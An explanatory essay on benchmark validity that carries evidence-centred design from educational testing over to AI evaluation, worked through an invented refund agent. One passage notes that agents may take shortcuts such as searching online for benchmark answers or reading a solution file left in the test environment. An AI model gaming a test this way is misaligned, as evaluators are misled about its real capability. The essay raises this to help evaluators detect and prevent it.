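# Evidence-centred benchmark design and the validity of AI evaluation results after deployment

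## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with rules for presenting them to an AI system and scoring its responses. MMLU, for years among the most popular benchmarks for language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics (Federiakin, 2025, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*). The topics range from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy, and a system's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers and buyers use such scores to compare systems, and sometimes to decide whether a system is ready for work.

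People read the score on those 15,908 questions as a sign of something wider, in this case general knowledge. The wider thing is a capability, meaning an ability or tendency that the makers of a benchmark want to measure but nobody can observe directly. Evaluators observe only a set of responses and have to infer the capability from them. Teachers likewise have to infer a pupil's proficiency from "the handful of things that students say, do, or make" (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005, *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*).

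In an AI benchmark, the responses come from the whole evaluated system, which comprises the model version, its instructions, tools and settings, and the software that runs it. The score applies to that combination, and not automatically to everything sold under the same brand name.

### One low score, two explanations

Robert Mislevy, a specialist in educational measurement at the University of Maryland, often illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment, which Eric Tucker retells in Getting Smart's *The Architecture of Inference*. An English-speaking chemistry expert is learning German. The expert and a German undergraduate both take a chemistry test in German, and the expert struggles with the essay. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the expert struggled because of weak chemistry or weak German.

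How much this matters depends on what the score is used to decide. The result is nearly useless to a laboratory that works in English, but a German school looking for a chemistry teacher might find it quite informative, because weak German would hurt the teacher's lessons as well as the test result.

The two explanations cannot always be fully separated. *Language effects in international testing* compares the English, French and Arabic versions of science items from PISA 2006, an international test of school pupils. It argues that language is an inextricable part of scientific literacy, whether or not the examiner intends it. If that is right, no translation can produce a score that measures only science, and test designers have to decide how much language to count as science.

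The psychologist Samuel Messick named the two basic ways in which a test can mislead. Both names refer to a construct, which is any attribute that a test measures indirectly, such as a capability. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something outside the capability, such as knowledge of German in a chemistry test. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out an important part of the capability, so that someone who lacks that part can still do well. Mislevy (2003), in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, treats both as alternatives to the tester's intended explanation of a performance.

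An invented case shows the same thing with AI. An online shop wants an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through software, to decide customers' refund requests. The shop tries the agent on a set of test requests, and the agent scores badly. It may be misapplying the refund policy, or it may be applying the policy correctly but writing its decisions in a format the scoring program cannot read.

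### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Testers in education and psychology have a common reference, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The 2014 edition defines validity as the extent to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses".

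Validity belongs to a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so according to the *Standards* it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying more. A school might use a mathematics test to place a pupil in a course, which assumes that the pupil will benefit from that course, or to award a diploma, which assumes that the pupil has mastered a curriculum. A college might use the same test to choose applicants, which assumes that those it admits are likely to succeed in later study. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the others, and whoever puts the scores to a new use is responsible for supporting that use. Similarly, a benchmark score might be good evidence for ranking two models but useless for deciding whether either of them should handle refunds.

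Five older terms remain handy for the kinds of evidence that bear on an interpretation:

- Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover the capability, without large gaps and without foreign matter.
- Convergent validity is the degree to which scores agree with other measures of the same capability.
- Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores stay distinct from measures of different capabilities.
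- Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts what later happens in use.
- External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and surroundings other than those of the test.

The *Standards* avoid labels such as "content validity" and "predictive validity" because they treat validity as a single thing to which different kinds of evidence contribute. This is fair, and in practice an interpretation seldom needs every kind equally. For years the US law school admission test included logic puzzles. A typical puzzle asks how to distribute five parakeets between two cages under a list of conditions. Lawyers do not solve such puzzles at work, but Mislevy explains that the test included them because students who can solve them tend to perform better in law school. The case for the puzzles is therefore predictive, and the objection that they look nothing like legal work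 does not refute it.

### From performance to decision

Testers borrowed a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958 to explain how evidence supports an interpretation. In this scheme, an argument has a claim, which is the proposition to be supported, data, which are the particular facts that support it, and a warrant, which is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. Mislevy and Riconscente illustrate the scheme with a court case. The claim is that the defendant stole a particular red car, and the data are a witness's report of seeing the defendant in a red car shortly after the theft. The warrant, which people would ordinarily leave unspoken, is roughly that a person who has just stolen a car is likely to be driving it. The testimony supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since a friend might have lent the defendant a different red car.

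Arguments from test results have the same structure. Mislevy gives the example of Sue, who answers the parakeet puzzle correctly. The claim is that Sue is good at analytical reasoning. The data are her answer and the logical structure of the puzzle, without which her answer means little. The warrant is that people who reason well analytically tend to do well on puzzles with that structure. The warrant rests on what Toulmin called backing, here a body of studies in which scores on such puzzles correlate with college grades and with employers' ratings of reasoning at work. A rival explanation is that Sue may have guessed, which becomes more plausible if the records show that she spent less than ten seconds on the puzzle.

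Sue's case stops at a claim about Sue. Usually somebody then acts on the claim, and the validity theorist Michael Kane made the action part of the argument. In Kane's approach, the tester sets out the whole network of inferences that leads from observed performances to conclusions and on to decisions, and then asks whether the network is complete and coherent and whether each inference in it is plausible. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for simulation-based training, contains a table of these inferences with the evidence that each one needs. Applied to the refund agent, the chain looks like this:

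1. Scoring: the mark for each decision has to capture what mattered in that decision. Careful scoring options support this step, and so does the selection and training of raters, the people or models that score the responses.
2. Generalisation: the total over the test requests has to stand for performance on all requests of the kind in the test. Here the support comes from how the shop sampled the requests, how many it used, and how well the raters agree.
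3. Extrapolation: performance in the test has to reflect performance with real customers, who send blurry photographs and lose their tempers. A realistic test setting helps.
4. Decision: performance at that level has to justify letting the agent pay out the shop's money.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. If the shop used a hundred times as many test requests, generalisation would become very secure, but extrapolation would be as doubtful as before.

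### Building the argument before the test

A critic can use Toulmin's and Kane's schemes to judge an existing test. Evidence-centred design applies the same reasoning earlier, when designers are still planning the test. Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond founded the method in *On the structure of educational assessments* (2003) because they wanted to design assessments for purposes and technologies that familiar kinds of test served badly. According to Mislevy and Haertel's *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing*, the method takes the view of assessment as argument, which Kane and Messick had made central to validation, and applies it "proactively to test design". *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, by Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), explains that in this method a score is the conclusion of an argument and not a direct reading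 of ability. The designers state every part of that argument before anyone writes an item or collects data.

They begin with the subject matter: what competent people know, what good work looks like, and in which situations the skill shows. Next they write the argument out in ordinary prose, with its claims and warrants. Only then do they draw up technical specifications, produce the items and give the test. (The order is looser in practice, and good designers go back and revise.) The specifications consist of five "models", a word that here means parts of a design and has nothing to do with AI models. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, the paper that later carried the method over to AI, summarise them along these lines:

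- The student model lists the attributes that the test measures, and ties them to the use of the test. If a school wants to know who needs remedial language classes, reading comprehension may belong on the list.
- The task model describes a pool of tasks that draw out evidence about those attributes.
- The presentation model fixes how a task reaches the student, down to the font size and the teacher's instructions, so that accidents of presentation do not leak into the scores.
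- The assembly model governs which tasks each student gets. When there are 100 questions and time for 20, it covers both the choice of the 20 and whether 20 are enough.
- The evidence model has two parts: rules for scoring a single response, and rules for combining the scores into a measurement of the attribute.

The main reason to do this work in advance is that many rival explanations for a score are much easier to exclude before the test than after it. In Mislevy and Riconscente's example, a test meant to show whether students remember formulas should not supply them. If the test is meant to show whether students can use formulas in practical problems, the designer can provide a formula sheet, which rules out forgetfulness as an explanation for low scores. Similarly, Mislevy's chemist could have been given a dictionary, or the same paper in English. Once the chemist has handed in a muddled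 essay, a rater can only guess how much chemistry the writer knows.

Writing down the claim before the questions also helps designers avoid deceiving themselves, because they can then discover that the test does not support the claim. They are much less likely to discover this if they write the questions first and then choose a name for what the questions measure.

Mislevy and Haertel report that an anonymous reviewer once asked whether evidence-centred design was just new words for what people were already doing. The complaint has some merit, since Mislevy and Riconscente acknowledge that effective test developers have long been guided by an argument from evidence to conclusions, though it often stayed in the background. Writing the argument down makes it easier to criticise, because subject experts, statisticians and programmers can each check the part they understand.

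### From school tests to AI benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks have often gathered a large body of questions first and explained only later, and vaguely, what the questions measure. Federiakin, who works in psychometrics (the science of measuring mental attributes), traces the difference between this approach and testing in psychology and education to two philosophies of measurement. Test developers in psychology and education try to show that the attribute causes the responses, so they work to rule out other causes. Benchmark developers seem to assume that the items represent the capability, which would mean that adding items improves the measurement. Because language models don't tire, a benchmark can include fifteen thousand questions.

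Federiakin argues that this approach is weak because something like mathematical reasoning shows itself in infinitely many situations. No set of items can be proven to represent all of them, and even a very large set can systematically miss an important aspect. Federiakin infers the philosophy behind the approach from benchmark practice, since benchmark papers do not state it. He also grants that large benchmarks have the advantage of reducing random error almost to nothing. Evidence-centred design takes much more labour. However, reducing random error helps with Kane's generalisation step and does not establish what the score measures.

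Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in research on language technology. They write that benchmark designers choose datasets and metrics based on tacit, untested assumptions about what the benchmark measures. They propose Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD), which adapts the five models of the educational framework into five modules: capability, content, adaptation, assembly and evidence. The capability module covers what the benchmark measures, and the other four cover the items, the test conditions and the scoring. For each module, designers must describe and justify their choices, and support the justification with evidence.

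The analogy between pupils and AI systems is weakest when it comes to change over time. Much of educational testing developed around traits, which Messick defined as "relatively stable" characteristics of a person. An AI system's characteristics can't be assumed to be stable. The company that supplies the refund agent's model may replace it over a weekend and keep the name. The shop may start to sell furniture and receive kinds of request that nobody thought to test. Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour, in its raters' standards or in its context of use (the users, tasks, data and surroundings in which it works). People may go on quoting the old score when the argument behind it no longer holds.

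Anyone who relies on a benchmark result therefore has to ask whether the interpretation was valid when the evaluators obtained the score and whether it is still valid.

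## Stating the claim, the use and the capability to be measured

Answering either question requires a written interpretation. Suppose the online shop asks whether its refund agent is "good at refunds". No test result can settle that, because the staff have not agreed what a good decision is or what they will do with the answer. Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD) therefore starts with the benchmark's intended use, before the first of its five modules. Liu and colleagues ask designers which systems they want to evaluate, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret and use them.

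The intended use may be a deployment decision, such as whether a hospital should adopt a program that summarises medical records. It may also be unrelated to any product, as when researchers compare the linguistic abilities of language models and humans. Liu and colleagues warn that designers who leave the use vague tend to choose whatever is convenient or customary, and that their benchmark may end up serving no particular purpose. Users can also make mistakes, such as running the benchmark on a kind of system that its designers never considered.

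*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates an evaluated system's identity, such as its version, from the conditions in which it operates, such as its settings, tools and query budget. For testing purposes, a refund agent that can look up orders is a different system from the same agent without that access.

### Describe, justify, support

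ECBD requires designers to describe, justify and support their choices in every module. The justification is only a hypothesis that a choice lets the module do its job. The shop, for example, might define a good refund decision as one that follows the written policy, and justify this by saying that its employees follow that policy too. If the records show that employees make exceptions every day, the justification fails, even if the description was clear.

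The evidence that designers gather for this purpose is largely validity evidence, which is evidence that the scores support the interpretation placed on them. It differs from capability evidence, which is what a system's responses show about the capability. For example, a language model that spots the mistake in "their going to the mall" provides a little capability evidence about its grammar. A study showing that such items reveal grammatical knowledge would be validity evidence.

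Support can come from theoretical work on the capability, a survey of the people who will rely on the system, a panel of experts who examine the test items, or an experiment that compares automatic scores with human ones. Convention alone does not count as support, because a method that suited one benchmark may not suit another that measures something else. Designers can work through all this with a worksheet of 20 questions, which outsiders can also use to examine existing benchmarks.

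### From a word to a definition

In the capability module, designers define what they want to measure, connect it to the intended use, and show that the definition has some basis in research or users' needs. In the worksheet, they also consider whether the evaluated systems could have the capability at all.

A capability needs to be defined even when its name is familiar, because people may use the same name for different skills. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a search tool for finding benchmark items that fit a particular use, gives the example of "coding ability". One practitioner may mean Python syntax, while another may mean concurrency in the language Go. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), some evaluators adopt labels such as "reasoning" and "helpfulness" from model development as though they needed no definition.

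Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how to use a method from the social sciences to turn such a word into something measurable. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators start with everything people might mean by that and narrow it to particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research in linguistics and social psychology to identify patterns in demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The number of these patterns in a piece of text measures how demeaning it is. The evaluators decide who will do the counting, and with what instructions, only after they have settled what to count.

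Wallach and colleagues keep the definition separate from the measuring procedure so that more people can criticise the definition. For example, a disabled reader may notice that the definition doesn't list the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", and can say so without understanding the scoring software.

A broad capability usually has to be broken into parts, and designers then need to explain how the parts combine. In the example of demeaning text, the parts can be added together. But the refund agent can decide well only if it both reads the facts of the case correctly and finds the rule that covers them, so being excellent at one does not make up for being very poor at the other.

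### What the designers of SuperGLUE and HELM left open

Liu and colleagues tried their worksheet on three existing benchmarks. The smallest, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions that people had entered into Google's search engine, each paired with a passage to use in answering it. The other two are collections that include BoolQ.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built the SuperGLUE benchmark to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding in English. They called for proposals, received about 30, and arrived at eight tasks. One of these, COPA, presents a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks for the more likely cause: the sun was rising, or the grass was cut. Wang and colleagues call this a causal reasoning task but, as Liu and colleagues point out, do not define causal reasoning or explain what it contributes to general language understanding.

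Wang and colleagues required every SuperGLUE task to test the ability to understand and reason about English texts. This links the tasks to general understanding only loosely, because a very large number of tasks would meet the requirement and it does not explain how these eight add up to general understanding. They also gave all eight tasks equal weight in the overall score because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. A theory of how the parts make up the whole might have supplied one. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticised the framing of SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE for suggesting that success on the chosen tasks is progress towards full language understanding.

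HELM, the benchmark that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced, is more explicit. Its designers connect an overall aim, practical utility, to seven qualities, among them accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Liu and colleagues credit them for this, but object that they use accuracy as an "umbrella term" for whichever accuracy-like metric is standard for a task. For summaries, that metric is ROUGE, which counts overlaps in wording with a reference summary. HELM has no separate definition of accuracy, so readers who doubt that overlapping words make a summary accurate have nothing to check ROUGE against. Carro and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators who equate a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate.

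Liu and colleagues also question the assumption that outsiders can measure fairness, bias and toxicity without knowing the social context. HELM's designers define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", but admit that the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified.

HELM leaves the interpretation of its results to users, who should first choose the tasks and metrics that matter to them. Such a general benchmark probably has no alternative, since nobody can foresee every use. But someone still has to argue that the results support each use, and many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff to do this.

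Liu and colleagues examined a small sample of three benchmarks. They read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the websites or code, and they acknowledge that they may have misread passages. Their findings therefore concern what designers reported. Wang and colleagues may have had a worked-out view of causal reasoning that they did not report, but users of SuperGLUE could not have relied on an unreported view.

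### A review of 445 benchmark articles

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review, suggests how common such gaps are. It started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed most of those that did not introduce a benchmark, and 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers answered the same questions about the phenomenon (their word for what a benchmark measures), the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

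Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. In 12.3% of the articles, the designers took all their test items from readily available datasets, while in 17.1% they drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

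Several of these figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 articles and agreed on whether an article defined its phenomenon only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. They also agreed poorly about sampling. The appendix contradicts the reported figures on whether contested or widely agreed definitions are more common, counting 225 contested and 203 widely agreed. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half".

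The reviewers agreed far more on whether an article's claims were consistent with the scope of its own definition, and in all but 18 cases they judged the claims consistent. Benchmark designers seem to seldom claim more than their definitions allow. The problem appears to be that the definitions themselves are missing or disputed.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. They recommend that designers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. When defining the phenomenon, designers should also say what the definition excludes and measure any parts of the phenomenon separately. Where no agreed definition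 exists, it can help to say what the phenomenon is not. For example, repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when its scores are also interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

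### Concepts that resist definition

Some words may be impossible to define this way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept to "intelligence". Competent people disagree endlessly about how to apply such a concept, whatever the evidence, because it both describes and appraises. If "general intelligence" is such a concept, no benchmark designer will find the correct definition.

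Benchmark designers don't need the correct definition of a capability, as long as they state the one they used. Wallach and colleagues note that social scientists have been measuring ideology and democracy for over fifty years while still arguing about what the words mean. The mathematics benchmark MATH is built around problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath around what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A system could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction, provided that nobody reports both results simply as "mathematical reasoning".

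A narrow definition supports only a narrow claim. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe a procedure for deciding how broad a claim to make. Evaluators state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. More general conclusions need stronger conditions, which require more evidence.

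Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a picture shows. The best reported error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model classifies images better but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

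The other common complaint is about paperwork. Liu and colleagues concede that following ECBD can be slow and expensive, and that people may treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Their worksheet carries a notice that it is not a checklist, but the notice won't prevent this. ECBD's requirement for supporting evidence offers more protection, because a good answer to it is a study or a set of records that others can inspect. Still, Liu and colleagues leave it to future research whether designers who use ECBD build better benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues reply that people who already think about their assumptions should need little effort to write them down, and may discover some they had missed. They also hold that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence, so a shop deciding on small refunds can reasonably do less than a hospital.

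### The refund agent's claim

The shop can now replace "good at refunds" with the testable claim that the agent's decision matches the written policy at least 95% of the time for English-language requests about orders under 200 euros. The evaluated system is one version of the model, with fixed instructions and settings and access to the order records. The head of customer service will use the result to help decide whether the agent may handle such requests without an employee's approval. The capability to be measured is applying the written policy to a customer's request. A test of this claim will not show how well the agent handles requests in German or orders of 200 euros or more, or how polite it is. The shop cannot take a ready-made test from HELM, whose 2022 version did not cover customer service.

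The shop's claim is about its agent's decisions, and it does not need to claim that the agent understands the policy. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a benchmark for a capability has to distinguish that capability's mechanism from other routes to the same success, which would be hard to do for a claim about understanding. The wording of the claim also determines what the agent has to produce. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) discusses OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark whose makers claim to evaluate reasoning grounded in source documents. A system must therefore use the sources correctly, even where the question asks only for a number. If the shop wanted to claim that its agent refuses refunds for the right reasons, it would have to examine the reasons as well as the decisions.

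The wording still has two problems. "Matches the written policy" assumes that the policy gives an answer, but a phrase like "reasonable wear" may leave the answer unclear. The shop has to clarify such phrases or exclude the requests that depend on them. The 95% is also an average, and "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) points out that a high average can hide low accuracy for a minority. If one request in twenty concerns goods damaged in transit, the agent could get all of those wrong and everything else right, and still meet the claim. A shop that cares about damaged goods needs a separate claim about them before anyone writes the test requests.

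## Choosing test items, test conditions and scoring rules

To test the claim that its agent's decisions match the written policy at least 95% of the time, the shop has to find suitable requests, decide what the agent will see when it handles them, choose how many to use, and write the scoring rules. In ECBD, these tasks belong to the content, adaptation, assembly and evidence modules, respectively.

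### Items that bring out the capability

In the content module, designers decide which items the benchmark may use. They have to explain how each item elicits evidence about the capability, so that systems with and without the capability would tend to respond differently. A single item doesn't need to test every part of the capability, since several items can cover it together.

An item can look relevant and still fail this requirement. Liu and colleagues cite an example from a 2021 study of stereotyping benchmarks by Blodgett and colleagues. One item in CrowS-Pairs, which is meant to detect whether language models favour stereotyped sentences, reads "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan. Most people there are Muslim." Both statements are true, so a model's preference for them may only reflect geographical knowledge, which is poor evidence that it will produce harmful stereotypes. If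 a benchmark contains many such items, its score partly measures factual knowledge, and evaluators have to read the items to find this out.

Designers who reuse other people's items run a similar risk. HELM's designers reused BoolQ's yes/no questions about passages to measure several things, including social bias, and Liu and colleagues found no argument or evidence that the questions suit that purpose. An argument is needed because the natural answer to a BoolQ question is "yes" or "no", and a single word offers hardly any sign of bias. Reuse is often sensible, but it requires a new argument that the items bring out the new capability.

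*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 99 tasks for AI agents that diagnose and maintain industrial equipment such as jet engines and batteries. Experts wrote the tasks and completed each one before release. Where the correct answer depended on a judgement about costs or safety rules, one expert derived it from published standards, a second derived it independently, and the team kept only the answers that matched.

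The experts revised or rejected any task they could not solve with the software tools they had built for the agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the benchmark towards agents that are good at using the available tools, over agents that can recognise when none of them is suitable.

The shop takes its requests from last year's records. It can't use the recorded decisions as the answer key, because employees sometimes made exceptions and the claim is about the written policy. So two employees decide each request again without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreements. They exclude requests that the policy leaves open, so the test can't show whether the agent notices them. They label a request "simple" if one rule decides it, and "complex" if several rules interact or the customer's story conflicts with the order record.

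### The conditions of the test

The adaptation module covers the conditions under which a system responds to an item: the instructions, any worked examples, the tools and settings, and sometimes extra training. Designers have to show that these conditions suit all the systems they want to test, because otherwise a low score may reflect the conditions rather than the system's capability.

HELM put five worked examples before each question, a technique called few-shot prompting. Within each dataset, it used the same examples and instructions for every question and every model. This makes the comparison consistent, but some models respond badly to particular prompt formats for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. A model may have ranked low because those five examples, or their layout, happened to suit it badly. Evaluators can detect this only by repeating the test with other examples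 and formats and checking whether the scores or the ranking change.

BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave the test conditions to users, so two published scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests. Liu and colleagues ask users to at least report the conditions they chose.

Whether HELM's designers were right to hold the prompt constant depends on what the scores are used to claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes how responses are scored from how they are produced. Evaluators should always score every system in the same way. They should also hold the prompt constant if they want to know how systems perform with that prompt. If they want to know what a model can do at its best, they may need to adjust the prompt for each model, because a prompt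 that suits a model badly is of little use for this purpose. HELM's constant prompt is therefore defensible for comparing models, if readers take the scores as performance with that prompt.

Evaluators must not tune prompts on the items they will report, because doing so inflates the score. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result, though it says the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages. With 400 requests, this split would leave the shop only 80 to 120 for the final result, which is too few for its purpose. The shop therefore collects 60 more requests for refining the agent's instructions, and nobody looks at the main 400 until the instructions are final.

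Test conditions can change results substantially. In some of their tests, Li and colleagues gave agents the relevant dataset along with the question, and in others the agents had to find and load it themselves. The success rate was 21.3 percentage points lower when the agents had to find the data. The relevant figure for a factory depends on whether its engineers will always supply the data or expect the agent to look for it.

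For the same reason, the refund agent should have the instructions, settings and access to order records that it will have in the live shop. But the order database now shows which of last year's requests ended in a refund, so an agent that looks up an order may find the answer. The International Network warns of similar shortcuts, such as searching for benchmark answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The shop hides the refund outcomes by giving the agent a copy of each order record as it stood on the day of the request.

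A leak of this kind raises the score, so it looks like success. To find one, evaluators have to read transcripts, the records of what the system did during the test. Transcripts may also help explain low scores by showing that the system misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer.

### How many items, and which ones

In the assembly module, designers choose items from the pool and argue that the selection yields enough evidence about every capability of interest. The simplest method is to use every item. If designers lack the time or money for that, they have to show that a smaller set does not add an unacceptable amount of error.

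HELM's designers used at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and Liu and colleagues found no description of how they picked them. A thousand items is enough for many purposes, but the selection method also matters, because a random sample supports conclusions about the whole dataset, while the first thousand items in a file might all concern the same topic. Someone with the dataset could check how much the selection affects scores by comparing results on several random sets of a thousand, but a reader with only the paper can't.

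Designers may have good reasons not to select test items at random. For instance, if they choose mostly difficult items, they can distinguish between two strong systems with a shorter test. But the average score on those items would be a poor estimate of how often either system is right on an ordinary mix of items.

The refund claim covers the shop's ordinary mix of requests. A fifth of the requests in the shop's pool are complex, so the shop randomly selects 320 of the simple requests and 80 of the complex ones. The International Network recommends choosing such numbers by power analysis, which calculates how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

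A number of test items that is large enough for the main claim may be far too small for a narrower one. For example, the test contains only about 20 requests about damaged goods. An agent that decides 86% of such requests correctly would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. A separate claim about damaged goods therefore needs a larger set of these requests.

### Scoring one response

The evidence module has the same two parts as the earlier version used in educational testing. Liu and colleagues call the scoring of single responses evidence extraction and the combining of those scores evidence accumulation. Either part can be sound while the other fails, so designers have to justify them separately.

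For extraction, designers have to say what they look at in a response and why it indicates the capability. Liu and colleagues examined three benchmarks, all of which used automatic metrics. Where the designers gave reasons for a metric at all, they mostly called it "standard" or said they were following earlier work.

HELM's metric for social bias was new. It counts words associated with demographic groups, such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people, in the text that a model produces, and compares the counts with a uniform distribution, in which every group appears equally often. Liu and colleagues credit HELM's designers with describing many of the choices behind the metric well, but find little justification for measuring racial bias with the groups "White", "Hispanic" and "Asian", or for taking equal frequency as the standard.

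Equal frequency is an unsuitable standard for many kinds of text. A good summary of Mexican news will contain many Hispanic surnames, which the metric would count as bias. The metric would also miss the bias of a model that mentioned all three groups equally often but insulted one of them each time. The designers could estimate how often the metric is wrong by asking people to judge the bias in a sample of texts and comparing their judgements with the metric's scores.

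Extraction also fails when the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such errors in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own successes and failures, so errors in the key had caused part of their apparent weakness.

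The refund agent enters its decisions in the shop's refund software. A program compares the decision and the amount with the answer key and marks the response correct only if both match. Checking the amount is worthwhile because the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench for every model they tested. When the program cannot read a decision, an employee reads it, and the shop records the formatting error separately from any error in applying the policy.

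### Language models as judges

A program can compare two amounts of money, but it can't easily tell whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model to score responses against a written marking scheme, and that model makes errors of its own.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a comparison between a model judge and human experts from PHMForge, which has several of the same authors. The comparison uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the same sample of 30 tasks, the model judge reached 0.61 and the human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82. The paper concludes that the judge is a weaker rater than the experts it is supposed to replace.

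In this comparison, according to Li and colleagues, the two experts rated the test tasks rather than answers to them, using a four-point scale. Their agreement was 0.78 on how realistic a task was, 0.74 on whether its stated difficulty was right, and 0.82 on whether the answer key was correct. The figures therefore bear on how well a model can review test items. A model might do better or worse when it marks agents' responses against a detailed scheme.

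The sample is also small, but a real gap seems likely because the 95% interval for even the lowest of the three human figures starts at 0.66. On 7 of the 30 tasks, the two experts themselves differed by at least two points on one of the questions.

The International Network advises evaluators to compare a model judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or marking schemes. The comparison needs repeating because a judge's standards may change over the following months.

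Sometimes evaluators can avoid using a judge. Patel and colleagues point to Gaia2, a benchmark for agents in which a program compares an agent's actions with a sequence that people have marked as correct. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the program had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, meaning nearly all the runs it accepted were correct and it accepted nearly all the correct ones.

The International Network warns that evaluators who use automatic scoring may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. The shop's staff should ask whether they chose to test decisions because decisions matter most or because a program can check them.

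### From item scores to a result

The agent decides 317 of the 320 simple requests and 71 of the 80 complex ones correctly. Its mean score is 97% (388 out of 400).

A different random draw of 400 requests would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much scores would vary from draw to draw. For items scored right or wrong, with a proportion p correct out of n items, it is:

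standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.97 × 0.03 / 400) ≈ 0.0085

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 95.3% to 98.7%. If the shop repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the agent's true accuracy on requests of this kind.

The lower end is just above the 95% that the shop claimed. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate near 100%, and the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 94.8% to 98.3%. I wouldn't read much into a difference of half a point, but the choice of formula decides whether the whole interval is above 95%.

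 If the shop wants an interval half as wide, it needs four times as many requests, or 1,600.

The mean also doesn't show that the errors were concentrated in the complex requests. The agent was right on 99.1% of the simple requests and 88.8% of the complex ones. Complex requests made up a fifth of the test but accounted for nine of the agent's twelve errors.

Evaluators who run each item more than once must also choose how to combine the results. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times because an agent often produces different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of three independent attempts at a task. Its expected score is 70% if evaluators average the results. It earns credit 97% of the time if they require at least one success, but only 34% of the time if they require three.

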